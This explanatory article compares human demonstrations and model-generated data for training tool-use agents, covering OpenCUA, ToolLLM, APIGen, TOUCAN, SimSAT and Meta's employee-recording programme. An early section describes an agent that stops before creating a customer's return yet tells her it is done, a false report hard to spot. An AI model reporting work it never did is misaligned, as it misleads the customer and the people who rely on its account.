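# Human annotation and synthetic supervision for tool-use agents: cost, domain coverage and the long tail of APIs

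## Tools, trajectories and the two ways to supply them

A tool-use agent is a language model that calls software functions or operates applications, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. The agent usually calls functions through an API (application programming interface), a defined set of functions through which one program can use another. Developers also call a single such function an API. "Tool" is a broader term that covers anything an agent can act through, including a web browser or a desktop spreadsheet. Models learn some tool use from the code and documentation in ordinary training text. Developers then train them for it directly, with examples of finished tasks or with practice on tasks that have checkable results.

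Those examples come either from human annotation, in which people demonstrate a task, write it or judge the result, or from synthetic supervision, in which models or programs do that work. How to divide the work between the two depends partly on cost and partly on whether generated examples teach the right things. The decision is hard because "examples" covers several different things, and because there are far more APIs than anyone has examples for.

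### One shop return, call by call

Suppose an online shop runs an agent for customer service. A customer, Dana, writes that the blue kettle from last week's order leaks and that she wants the money back on her card. She gives her email address. The agent has a written policy (returns within 30 days of delivery, refunds only to the original means of payment) and the definitions of a dozen functions. A good attempt takes three calls:

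1. `find_orders(email="dana@example.com")`. The shop's software returns two orders: 5530, from March, and 5571, from last week.
2. `get_order(order_id="5571")`. The reply gives a delivery date four days ago, a white kettle (item K-19), a blue kettle (item K-20) and a payment by the card ending in 4417.
3. `create_return(order_id="5571", item_id="K-20", refund_to="card-4417")`. The reply confirms return R-902, with a refund of $39 pending and a postage label on its way by email.

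The agent then tells Dana that the return is open, the label is in her inbox and the refund will follow once the parcel arrives. The full record, from her request to that last message, is a trajectory. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorPilot*, write the core of it as τ = (u, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where u is the request, each a is a call and each o is the reply to it. Here the agent makes three calls, so T is 3, and the closing message is not part of the formula.

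The agent can fail differently at each step. At the first call, it may pick the wrong tool, such as `search_products`, which finds kettles for sale and nothing about Dana. At the second, it may pass the wrong argument. Order 5530 is a valid order, so the call will succeed and the mistake may surface much later or never. Errors do the most harm at the third call, because it is the one that changes something. `cancel_order` is the wrong tool for a parcel that has already arrived, and passing K-19 sends back the wrong kettle. An agent that goes straight from `find_orders` to `create_return` has the order of the calls wrong and will have to invent an item number. The agent may also stop too early, after reading the order and seeing that the kettle qualifies, and write to Dana about her return without having created one in the shop's database.

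*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early test of tool use, compares API calls to mathematics because both tolerate little error. It lists wrong API names, wrong parameters and wrong call order as mistakes that leave the user's need unmet. Stopping early has the same result and is arguably the hardest mistake to catch by eye, since the final message reads just as well as an honest one.

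### Tasks, trajectories and checks

Teaching an agent to handle Dana's return requires a task, a trajectory and a verifier. The task consists of her request, the policy, and the state of the shop's database when she writes. The trajectory is a worked example of the return done properly. The verifier is a program, model or person that decides whether an attempt completed the task. For Dana's return, a short program would be enough. After the agent finishes, the program would check that the database has exactly one new return, for item K-20, with the refund going to card 4417, and that nothing else has changed, regardless of the steps the agent took.

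People or models can supply the tasks, the trajectories and the checks. A support worker can copy a request from last month's tickets, or a model can make one up. A person can carry out the task while software records each action, or a model can attempt it. Either can write the checking program or read the outcome. Claims that agents need human data, or no longer need it, therefore mean little unless they specify which of the three they cover. API-Bank uses both sources. Computer science students wrote and labelled its 314 test dialogues, while language models generated its 1,888 training dialogues. BehaviorPilot, from December 2026, used models for the tasks, the trajectories and the checks.

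The calls also need something to run against, and Huang and colleagues sort earlier work by what developers used. Some used real services, which may charge for access, limit requests or go offline. Others had a language model write each reply, with no working software behind it (a simulated tool response). This is convenient, but the reply may not match what the real tool would have done. A third group built an executable environment, which is working software with a database in which a call such as `create_return` adds a row. The choice limits what a verifier can do, because a program cannot look up return R-902 if a model wrote the replies and there is no database.

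### What each training method consumes

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce the actions in given trajectories. The model under training, the student, gets Dana's request and has to predict the first call. It then gets the request, the first call and the reply, and has to predict the next one. Training raises the probability of the recorded actions, that is, it maximises

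Σₜ log p(aₜ | u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

over all the trajectories in the set. The shop's replies are there as context, and the student does not have to reproduce them. No verifier appears anywhere in the formula. If the recording returns the white kettle, the student learns to return the white kettle. Fine-tuning therefore needs trajectories, and needs somebody to have thrown out the bad ones beforehand.

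Reinforcement learning can do without demonstrations. The model attempts the task itself, usually several times, a verifier scores every attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Huang and colleagues used a common variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the credit for attempt i depends on how its score r compares with the rest of its group:

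Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If four attempts at Dana's return score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This method therefore needs verifiers, as well as tasks that the model solves only some of the time. For this stage, Huang and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that their student model had solved in some but not all of four attempts.

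Reinforcement learning can't improve a student that never succeeds, which is one good reason to fine-tune first. BehaviorPilot follows this usual sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview built 100 executable environments and wrote tasks, reference solutions and verifiers for them. Qwen3.6-27B then attempted the tasks as the teacher, the model that produces the trajectories. The researchers kept the attempts that passed the verifier and showed the intended behaviour, a little over 9,000. They fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-8B on these attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Its average over three tests rose from 27.8 to 40.6.

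It is much easier to produce trajectories from a task and a verifier than to derive a verifier from a trajectory, and this matters a good deal for deciding who should supply what. Given a task and a verifier, a capable enough model can try repeatedly, and the attempts that pass can be kept as trajectories. A recording of a clerk booking Dana's return shows one good route, but it doesn't establish whether another route or another final state of the database would also have been acceptable.

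### How many APIs there are

The long tail of APIs consists of the many APIs that are each rarely used and so appear little, or not at all, in training data. An agent's training data probably includes thousands of examples of a popular weather or payments API, but may include none for a regional ferry company's booking system. Nobody has a complete count of these APIs, and the partial counts measure different things.

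Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, says its network has more than 100,000 public APIs. API Evangelist's directory, *API Providers*, lists 50,169 organisations. Many of them have several APIs, but the directory places 16,680 in its lowest band, for those with minimal signs of an API programme.

The fastest-changing figures come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers use MCP servers to make a service available to agents as a set of tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and usually a description. The MCP project opened a preview of its official public registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, swept that registry twice and found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22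 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. A separate census, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), found 21,643 in August. The difference between the two August counts equals about thirteen days of growth at Afsar's rate, so they roughly agree if the census ran about two weeks before Afsar's second sweep.

Registry entries contain no tool definitions, according to that census, so counting tools requires starting the servers or reading their code. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) read the code. They reduced 368,754 listings from 17 marketplaces to 124,267 distinct projects and extracted 1,328,233 tools. About 85% of the tools serve fields other than software development.

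That number should be discounted for two reasons, the first being that many servers don't work. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine and come through one common package channel, and tried each once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and responded, 37.5% failed to start properly, and 13.3% required credentials. Servers on the open internet fare no better. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 addresses accepted a connection. If half of the 1.3 million tools don't work (a rough guess, since these samples cover different populations), about 650,000 remain.

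Many of the tools also do the same job. Tang and colleagues sorted their collection into 58,915 capabilities, each a single operation on a single kind of resource. Sending an email through Gmail is one capability, and 18 tools offer it. By this sorting, 98.5% of tools have at least one alternative, though nearly a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool. The sorting is approximate (in a sample they checked, 85% of the pairs grouped together were comparable), but it suggests the tail is about twenty times shorter when one counts operations instead of tools. Afsar compared the wording of 2,766 tools from the servers that did start and found no near-duplicates between different servers. The sample is small, and the method doesn't compare meanings. Still, the two results fit together. The same operation recurs under different names and with different inputs, so an agent that has learned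 one Gmail tool still has to read the definition of the next.

None of this includes the APIs that companies build for their own use, which no directory lists and which may well be the majority. API Evangelist (2024) cites a Postman breakdown of 56% private, 26% open to partners only and 18% public. Akamai's *API Security Impact Study* (2026), a survey of 1,840 security professionals, puts the median company's inventory above 5,900 APIs and the top quarter's above 29,400, including any public ones. Akamai sells API security, and about a quarter of its respondents said they had no full inventory, so these figures are only rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. Documentation inside companies is also often poor. In Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), a survey of more than 5,700 people who mostly build software, 55% struggled with inconsistent documentation and 34% could not find APIs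 that already existed. Outside annotators, and models that generate examples from documentation, have even less information than people inside the company.

All of these are counts of what exists. None of them includes how often anyone calls a given API, so they set an upper limit on the long tail but don't measure it.

### The tests

Researchers compare training data mostly by training a student on it and running the student on a standard test. Eight such tests matter here.

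| Test | What the agent has to do | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Write code that calls the APIs of simulated everyday apps, such as mail and payments | Programs that inspect the apps' databases, for unwanted changes too |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) | Choose functions and fill in their arguments, in some parts over several turns | Mostly comparison with reference calls or results |
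| τ-bench | Serve a shop or airline customer, played by a language model, under a written policy | Mainly comparison of the final database with the correct one |
| τ²-bench | The same, plus telecom support in which the customer also operates tools | Mainly the final state of the records and the customer's device |
| OSWorld | Operate a real desktop system by mouse and keyboard | Scripts that inspect files, settings and applications |
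| WebArena | Use a browser on self-hosted working websites, such as a shop and a forum | Programs that check the answer or the state of the site |
| WebVoyager | Complete tasks on popular live websites | People, or a model that looks at screenshots |
| Online-Mind2Web | Complete tasks on a wider range of live websites | People, or a model built to agree with them |

Dana's return would fit easily into τ-bench, but even the broader tests cover few tools compared with the long tail of APIs. Afsar went through the 13 of 20 files in BFCL version 4 that list tool definitions and counted 2,724 tools after removing exact repeats.

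### Three views on who should supply what

One view is that trajectories should come from demonstrations by people who know the job. Its supporters argue that a skilled clerk handling an awkward return uses judgement that no documentation spells out and that a model would not reliably invent.

The opposing view is that models should generate nearly everything: the tools, the tasks, the demonstrations and, in recent systems, the checks. Its supporters argue mainly that there are too many tools for human annotation. More than a million are public and an unknown number are private, so they believe people could never record examples for more than a small fraction.

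The remaining view divides the work according to the asymmetry between the training methods. Experts write the tasks and the checks, because human knowledge is hardest to replace in deciding what counts as a correct return. Models produce the demonstrations by attempting the tasks until they pass. This approach works only if the checks are reliable, because an agent trained against a check that misses the mistaken return of the white kettle will eventually make that mistake.

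## The view that people should demonstrate the work

The argument for human demonstrations is that people already do the work and much of what they know about it is unwritten. The clerk who would otherwise handle Dana's return may know that choosing "faulty" rather than "unwanted" on the returns form makes the postage free, or that the leaking kettles come from one bad batch and the warehouse wants the serial number. The shop's policy mentions neither, and a model that generates practice examples has only that policy and the function definitions to work from. It will probably produce returns with no serial number, and a student model trained on them will leave the number out too.

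Supporters make a similar argument about goals. A model inventing a task for a spreadsheet program may well base it on what the menus offer, whereas a person opens the program because two bank statements disagree. People also work on cluttered machines with their own settings and habits, and they make mistakes and repair them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, recorded tens of thousands of desktop tasks and found that scrolling made up 5.5% of actions on Macs but 2.1% on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They attributed the Mac figure to trackpads. A model writing examples from a manual would have no way of getting such proportions right, though it is less clear that an agent needs to match them.

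AI companies evidently think human knowledge is worth paying for. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to them, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $130 per contractor per day. The total isn't broken down by type of work, so demonstrations may be only a small part of it.

### From a screen recording to a trajectory

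OpenCUA is an open package of software, data and models for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots of a desktop and control the mouse and keyboard. Its dataset, AgentNet, consists of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers while a recorder ran in the background. The recorder captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen.

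Annotators chose their own tasks, because people know different programs. The team gave them a list of about 200 popular programs and websites, from Photoshop to Booking.com, and limited the number of tasks for each. Annotators who were short of ideas could look in YouTube tutorials. The team asked for more than 15 steps per task and rejected tasks with fewer than 5. The annotators were real people on real machines, but they picked a program from a list and then thought of something to do with it, whereas the clerk at her desk starts with a problem she needs to solve, such as two bank statements that disagree.

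A raw recording is far too dense to train on, since a typical task produces thousands of low-level signals. A program with fixed rules keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, joins consecutive key presses into a piece of text, merges scrolls in the same direction and turns Ctrl and C into a single shortcut. This leaves a short list of actions such as `click(x, y)` and `write(text)`. The average task in AgentNet has 18.6 actions.

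Each action also needs a picture of the screen just before it. The program goes back to before the pointer began to move and takes the last frame that looks different. It doesn't use the frame at the moment of the click because the pointer is already on the right button by then, and a student could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

Annotators then reviewed and edited their recordings and wrote down the goal of each task. Wang and colleagues accepted demonstrations with mistakes, though earlier projects had insisted on flawless ones, arguing that an agent trained only on perfect runs gets no practice at noticing errors and recovering from them. Reviewers checked every task by hand and rated it rejected, ok, good or excellent, depending on how clear, varied and complex it was.

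To protect privacy, annotators signed a consent form that prohibited them from recording private information, and nothing left their computers until they uploaded it themselves. Team members and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checked the tasks for private information. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of each task as none, low, medium or high. It was fast but raised false alarms, for example over a password field that stayed empty. People judged such cases better, but they took longer and didn't always agree. The team rejected any task that contained private information.

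Collecting AgentNet took six months and cost about $32,000, including the reasoning text that a model wrote afterwards. The dataset covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites, with about 12,000 tasks on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu. AndroidControl, an earlier set of phone tasks, has 15,283 tasks, but they average only 5.5 steps. The people behind AgentNet came from several places. The counts below are from before the final verification.

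| Source of annotators | People | Accepted tasks | Tasks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal students | 38 | 4,943 | 130 |
| External students | 135 | 5,168 | 38 |
| Prolific, a crowd-work platform | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |
| Total | 634 | 24,095 | 38 |

Students supplied 42% of the tasks, annotation companies 53%, and Prolific workers only 5%, although nearly half of the 634 people came from Prolific. The dataset therefore mostly reflects the habits of far fewer than 634 people. It also contains less professional knowledge than supporters of demonstrations might hope. GPT-4o classified 30.6% of the tasks as involving more than one application or website, but only 12.9% as needing professional knowledge.

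### The reasoning that a model added

A recording contains what a person did but not why. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 27,000 trajectories of screenshots and actions alone, and the resulting agent completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the test on a real desktop system. Adding more recordings brought only limited gains. They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write out the missing thoughts behind the actions.

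Claude did three jobs. As a "reflector", it compared the screenshots before and after each action and decided whether the step was correct and necessary. If the step was wrong or redundant, Claude explained why, and training skipped that step. As a "generator", it wrote the reasoning that might have led to each action, using the task, the earlier steps and the action. For clicks, it also got a red marker on the exact spot and an enlarged picture of the area. As a "summarizer", it rewrote vague goals to fit what the annotator had actually done and scored the trajectory for efficiency and difficulty.

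The student then learns to write out its reasoning before it acts. If cₜ is the reasoning at step t, and "history" stands for the task and everything up to that point, fine-tuning maximises the sum over all steps of

log p(cₜ | history) + log p(aₜ | cₜ, history)

The AgentNet data that the student trains on is partly synthetic, although AgentNet is usually counted as human data. Claude wrote the reasoning cₜ for each action aₜ that the annotator supplied. An action usually takes one short line, whereas the reasoning can run to a paragraph, so Claude wrote most of the text that the student learns to reproduce. Claude also helped word the tasks and choose which human steps the student learns from.

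With the full method and roughly the same number of trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 18.5% on OSWorld. The rise from 4.4% can't all be attributed to the added reasoning, because the full method also includes several earlier screenshots at each step and a large amount of general training text. A narrower experiment with 17,000 trajectories isolates part of the reasoning's effect. Replacing short model-written reasoning with longer reasoning that includes reflection on errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

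The best argument for having people demonstrate the work is that they know things nobody has written down, but a recording captures this knowledge only through its effect on their actions. If the clerk asks Dana for the serial number because of the bad batch, Claude will have the request but no information about the batch. It will write a plausible but quite possibly wrong reason, and the student will learn that guess along with the clerk's action. Asking annotators to explain their actions as they work would avoid this, but it would slow them down and interrupt the natural behaviour the recorder is meant to capture.

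### How far more demonstrations help

To measure the effect of data quantity, Wang and colleagues trained student models on random samples of different sizes and tested them on OSWorld, a similar test for Windows, and 100 held-out AgentNet tasks. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu tasks raised the average score by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS tasks raised it by 125%. If the growth was steady over those ranges, each doubling of the data improved the average by about 35% to 45%. These are relative gains from a low starting point, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen with ten times as much data.

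Demonstrations on one operating system also helped on another, though the transfer was only partial. OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, yet a student's score there rose from 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu tasks to 18.5% with 27,000 tasks, 17,000 of them from Windows and macOS. Students trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, and those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on the other two tests.

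This is good evidence that more demonstrations make a better agent, at least once a model has added the reasoning. But none of these experiments included a student trained on the same number of generated trajectories, so they don't show that a person had to provide the demonstrations.

The team's largest model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, when allowed up to 100 steps. The model it started from completed 5.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the comparison, completed 61.4%. The OpenCUA-72B and Claude results date from 2025 and don't show what the best agents can do now. Even then, the gap between them was hard to interpret because Anthropic had not disclosed its training data. OpenCUA-72B's score also doesn't isolate the effect of human demonstrations, because its training set included, besides the recordings, 8,000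 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced by attempting tasks on Ubuntu with the help of a second model.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that making AgentNet bigger takes more people, however smooth the recorder is. They trained two of their models on 41,428 trajectories, more than they released, with Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, providing the extra Ubuntu tasks. They also concede that annotators may not know the best way to do a task, such as using keyboard shortcuts or a short script. This can affect whether the agent succeeds as well as how fast it is. When asked to reopen the last closed browser tab, one of their agents sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many steps and gives it more chances to fail.

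Recordings are also hard to use for agents that work through APIs. A clerk who fills in a returns form has probably never seen `create_return`, so her recording contains clicks and typing but no function calls. AgentNet's actions are likewise all clicks, key presses and similar inputs. Someone would have to work out which call corresponds to which part of the form before an API agent could copy her, and many functions have no form at all. Turning recordings into a 100-task test took Wang and colleagues extra work, because the annotator had shown only one correct action at each step and they had to add alternatives by hand.

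### Meta records its own staff

A company could ease the shortages of labour and expertise by recording skilled people at the jobs they already have. Meta tried this in April 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative. Software on US employees’ work computers captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a set list of work applications and websites, according to a memo seen by Reuters and reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). The memo told employees that they could help simply by doing their daily work.

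The company's stated reason is close to the argument for AgentNet. A spokesperson told Roytburg that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and mentioned mouse movements, buttons and drop-down menus. The wider aim was to build agents that do work tasks on their own, according to the Reuters report in Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, added an argument about skill at a staff meeting in May. He said that models were at a stage where they "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the people available through contractors, the technology news site DIGIT reported. The two arguments are in some tension. If the models' weakness is drop-down menus, almost anyone who uses a computer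 could demonstrate them. The reason to record clever employees is their judgement, which keystrokes and screenshots capture only indirectly.

Many employees objected. They started a petition and left flyers reading "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" in meeting rooms and on vending machines. The flyers appeared about a week before Meta was due to lay off 10% of its workforce, and many employees thought they were helping to design their own replacements, according to the Reuters report in RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. Others worried that the software would also pick up things like passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

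Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, initially told staff that they could not opt out on a work laptop. In June, after more than 1,500 people had signed the petition, the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The opponents wanted Meta to end the programme altogether.

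A data security failure stopped Meta's employee-tracking programme first. Meta had said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose. On 18 June the company found that other staff could access employees' data, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*, which cites Reuters. According to a security notice, 45,000 database tables were exposed. Their contents included private conversations and performance data, according to documents cited in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta told WIRED that it had no indication at that stage that any employee had viewed the data improperly. Bosworth later said that a researcher had moved sensitive data to the wrong place and that no outsider had broken in, The Next Web's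 *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reported.

Meta suspended the programme and had not restarted it by mid-September, when the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. The episode therefore does not show whether recordings of skilled work make better agents, and there is still little evidence for that part of the view.

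AgentNet's privacy protections depended heavily on its small scale and artificial setting. Annotators chose when to record, worked on tasks that involved nothing confidential, and reviewed the recording before anyone else saw it. Someone recorded all day at an ordinary job can do none of this properly, and their screen is full of information about other people. A recording of the clerk would include Dana's address and the last digits of her card without her consent. Collecting finished work raises the same problem. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with instructions to remove confidential material first. That leaves each contractor to judge what a former employer would consider confidential.

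Wang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for consent biases AgentNet's sample of computer users, because it leaves out everyone who understood the risks and declined. The researchers accept this bias in order to collect data responsibly. Compulsory recording would have let Meta avoid most of it, but the company has indicated that participation will be optional if the programme returns. The recordings would then come from the employees who mind least, and those who handle salaries, legal disputes or medical leave would have good reason to decline.

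## The view that models should generate tools, tasks and demonstrations

Supporters of generated data first point to the number of tools. Even if each of AgentNet's 22,625 tasks had demonstrated a different API, the set would cover less than 2% of the 1.3 million public tools. A model can write a request for any tool that has a definition and then attempt it. The same program works for a weather service and a regional ferry company, so nobody has to find a clerk who knows the ferry company's booking system.

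Generated examples also come as the function calls the student model needs, rather than as recorded clicks. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pipeline twice to produce training data for two tests, one in which agents write Python code and one in which they fill in calls in a fixed text format (JSON). The customers in such examples don't exist, so they have no private messages to expose, whereas employees' messages were exposed at Meta.

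Developers can also decide what the data contains, whereas AgentNet's annotators mostly chose their own tasks. Lee and colleagues counted how often each API had appeared and steered new tasks towards the neglected ones. Of their 1,062 APIs, 1,058 ended up in at least one successful trajectory. With BehaviorPilot, Huang and colleagues aimed new tasks at the student's weaknesses. After each round of training they measured its success rate s on 100 kinds of behaviour, such as recovering from an error, and divided the next batch of B tasks in proportion to the failures:

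Qₖ = B · (1 − sₖ) / Σⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

If two behaviours had success rates of 80% and 40%, and there were 2,000 tasks to divide between them, the stronger behaviour would get 500 and the weaker one 1,500. Three rounds of this raised the student's average on τ²-bench from 44.8 to 50.7. The number of tasks also grew from about 4,000 to 10,000, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

The tool's replies are the hard part to generate. A model can write Dana's request and a plausible first call from the documentation alone, but the second call depends on what the shop's software returns. Developers can get replies by calling real services, simulating responses or running executable environments. They can also have a model write the entire exchange at once, including the replies, using a web page as a guide.

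### Calls to real tools

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early large attempt that used real services. The researchers collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer access to their services, and kept the 16,464 that seemed reliable. They gave ChatGPT the documentation for a few sampled APIs at a time, along with three of 48 examples written by human experts, and had it write instructions that would need those APIs. Random combinations of tools rarely make a sensible request, so the researchers combined tools from the same category or collection. The process produced nearly 200,000 instructions.

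ChatGPT also had to carry out the instructions. In the usual method, ReACT, a model reasons briefly, makes a call, reads the reply and continues, but it cannot go back. One mistaken call can trap it in a loop of similar mistakes. Qin and colleagues therefore let the model abandon a path, return to an earlier point and try something different, while still seeing its previous attempts. In Dana's case, a model that opened order 5530 and found no kettle could go back to the list and open 5571. This is a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before starting another. It suits this task because the search can stop at the first path that works.

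In a trial with ChatGPT, ReACT completed 35.3% of instructions. Repeating ReACT until it had cost as much as the search raised this to 44.5%, while the search completed 63.8%. ChatGPT also judged whether each attempt had passed, and agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. The final dataset has 126,486 instructions with solutions and contains 469,585 real calls.

A search like this works best when calls only read information, because going back to an earlier point in the conversation doesn't cancel a return that `create_return` has opened in the shop's database. Lee and colleagues put ToolLLM among the many datasets that focus on read-only APIs, which leaves out the step where Dana's agent could do the most harm.

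### Three filters for a generated call

A year later, in *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) kept 3,539 of ToolLLM's 16,464 APIs. They removed those that were poorly documented, returned errors or timed out, as well as those that took no parameters, so not every API they removed had stopped working. They added 134 Python functions and had models write requests together with the calls that would answer them.

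Three filters then checked each example. The format filter, a program, rejected answers it could not parse and calls to functions or parameters that don't exist. The execution filter ran each call and rejected it if the service returned an error. The semantic filter, another language model, checked whether the call and its result matched the request. If a user asked for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris and the only call was for Palo Alto, the example would pass the first two filters and fail the third.

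Liu and colleagues compared several generators. These three each produced 40,000 examples:

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic check | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |

Running the calls does not catch every bad example, particularly when the generator is weak. Among the calls that ran successfully, the semantic filter rejected 6% of DeepSeek-V2-Chat's and 32% of DeepSeek-Coder-33B's, which the judging model judged to answer the wrong question. The published set of about 60,000 examples comes from the two better generators.

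### 1.5 million trajectories from 495 servers

APIGen's examples stop after the model has responded to one request. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) used real tools, found through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for longer tasks. They began with about 2,800 MCP servers and removed those that they couldn't reach over the web or that required credentials such as an API key. That left 871, of which 495 worked properly when tested.

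Five models wrote tasks for these servers, each requiring up to three tools. Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, scored the tasks from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including realism and difficulty. Three teacher models then attempted the tasks using real tool calls. Programs discarded attempts with failed connections or tool errors, and another model scored the rest for completeness and conciseness. To add variety, Xu and colleagues rewrote tasks for different kinds of user, extended some into conversations, and paired others with the wrong tools so that the correct response was to make no call. The dataset has 1,527,259 trajectories.

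For their own training they used 119,300 of the better examples. The extensions mattered more than the scale. A 14-billion-parameter student model scored 44.5% on the retail part of τ-bench before training and 37.0% after training on the basic single-request examples, even though every reply in them came from a real tool. With all the extensions added, it scored 48.5%.

TOUCAN covers a little over 2,000 tools, about 0.15% of the public tools, with hundreds of trajectories per tool. The ban on credentials excludes Notion and GitHub, as Xu and colleagues note, and would also exclude almost anything tied to a customer's account. Even without the ban, an outside researcher could hardly practise returns on Dana's shop. Fees, request limits and outages slow down work with the remaining tools. The team describes real execution as "often slow and costly" and plans to train a model that imitates tools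 instead.

### Letting a model play the tool

Lee and colleagues at Apple built SimSAT, a pipeline that needs no working tools. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the names of 12 broad domains, such as finance and travel, and one sample entry to show the layout. Gemini invented 65 applications and specified 1,062 APIs for them, including the inputs and response format for each. A program checked that every specification was complete, but nobody implemented the APIs.

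Another model, GLM-4.7, wrote the tasks. Each prompt specified the difficulty, the number of applications, whether the task should read data, change it or both, and the type of reasoning required. A judging model rejected about 70% of the tasks as unsolvable, badly formed or inconsistent with the prompt. Tasks written from API specifications tend to read like instructions for a machine, so GLM-4.7 rewrote the remaining ones as short requests like those a user would make. If a rewrite failed its check, the researchers kept the original.

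GLM-5.1 then served as both the teacher, which made the calls, and the simulator, which wrote the replies. For each reply, the simulator received the API's specification, the call, the task, a made-up user profile, the date and the earlier calls to the same application. In one trajectory, the user wants everything over $20 removed from a food delivery cart. The simulator generates a cart with five items, and the teacher removes the ribeye and the salmon. When the teacher opens the cart again, the simulator lists the other three items with the correct new total.

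A program rejects calls with missing or mistyped arguments before they reach the simulator, and checks that each reply has the right structure. The model also reviews its own replies for contradictions and has a few attempts to correct them. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each completed trajectory three times, and the majority verdict is used.

| Stage, both formats together | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks written | 82,352 |
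| Tasks accepted | 25,729 |
| Trajectories completed | 18,682 |
| Trajectories kept | 13,506 |

About one task in six became a training example. Human annotators reviewed 100 trajectories that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. They disagreed with 8 of the acceptances and 2 of the rejections.

Simulated tools are weakest at remembering what earlier calls changed. Lee and colleagues had a stronger model review 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 successful trajectories, and it found 96.0% of them valid. With nearly 27 calls per trajectory, that leaves an average of about one invalid reply in each. For 469 calls that read something an earlier call had changed, only 88.7% of the replies were right, and the rest were invalid or lost track of the change. Dana's agent might, for example, open a return, look it up and find that it doesn't exist, and a student model trained on that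 trajectory could learn to carry on regardless.

The simulator receives only the history of the application in use, so a refund in the shopping app may never appear in the customer's banking app. It is also given the task, which helps it generate a cart that needs cleaning up but may make the simulated world more convenient than the real one, where the order a customer describes sometimes can't be found.

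### Building the software

In an executable environment, a call a moves the database from state s to a new state s′ and returns a reply o:

(s′, o) = T(s, a)

T is ordinary code. SimSAT has no s. Its simulator predicts o from the text in front of it, and the state exists only insofar as the model can work it out from earlier calls. Writing T for one shop is a manageable job for a programmer, but writing it for a thousand different services is not, and this is the work that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, handed to GPT-5. (Despite the shared surname, this is a different team from OpenCUA's.)

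The process started with 100 names of popular domains, which GPT-5 expanded into 1,000 scenarios such as an online shop. For each scenario, GPT-5 first wrote ten user tasks. It then designed the database tables these tasks would need, filled them with sample records, specified the tools and wrote the code behind them. Finally, for each task, it wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt. Programs ran each part as it was finished and returned any error message to GPT-5, which could try again up to five times. This produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The environments average about 2,000 lines of code each.

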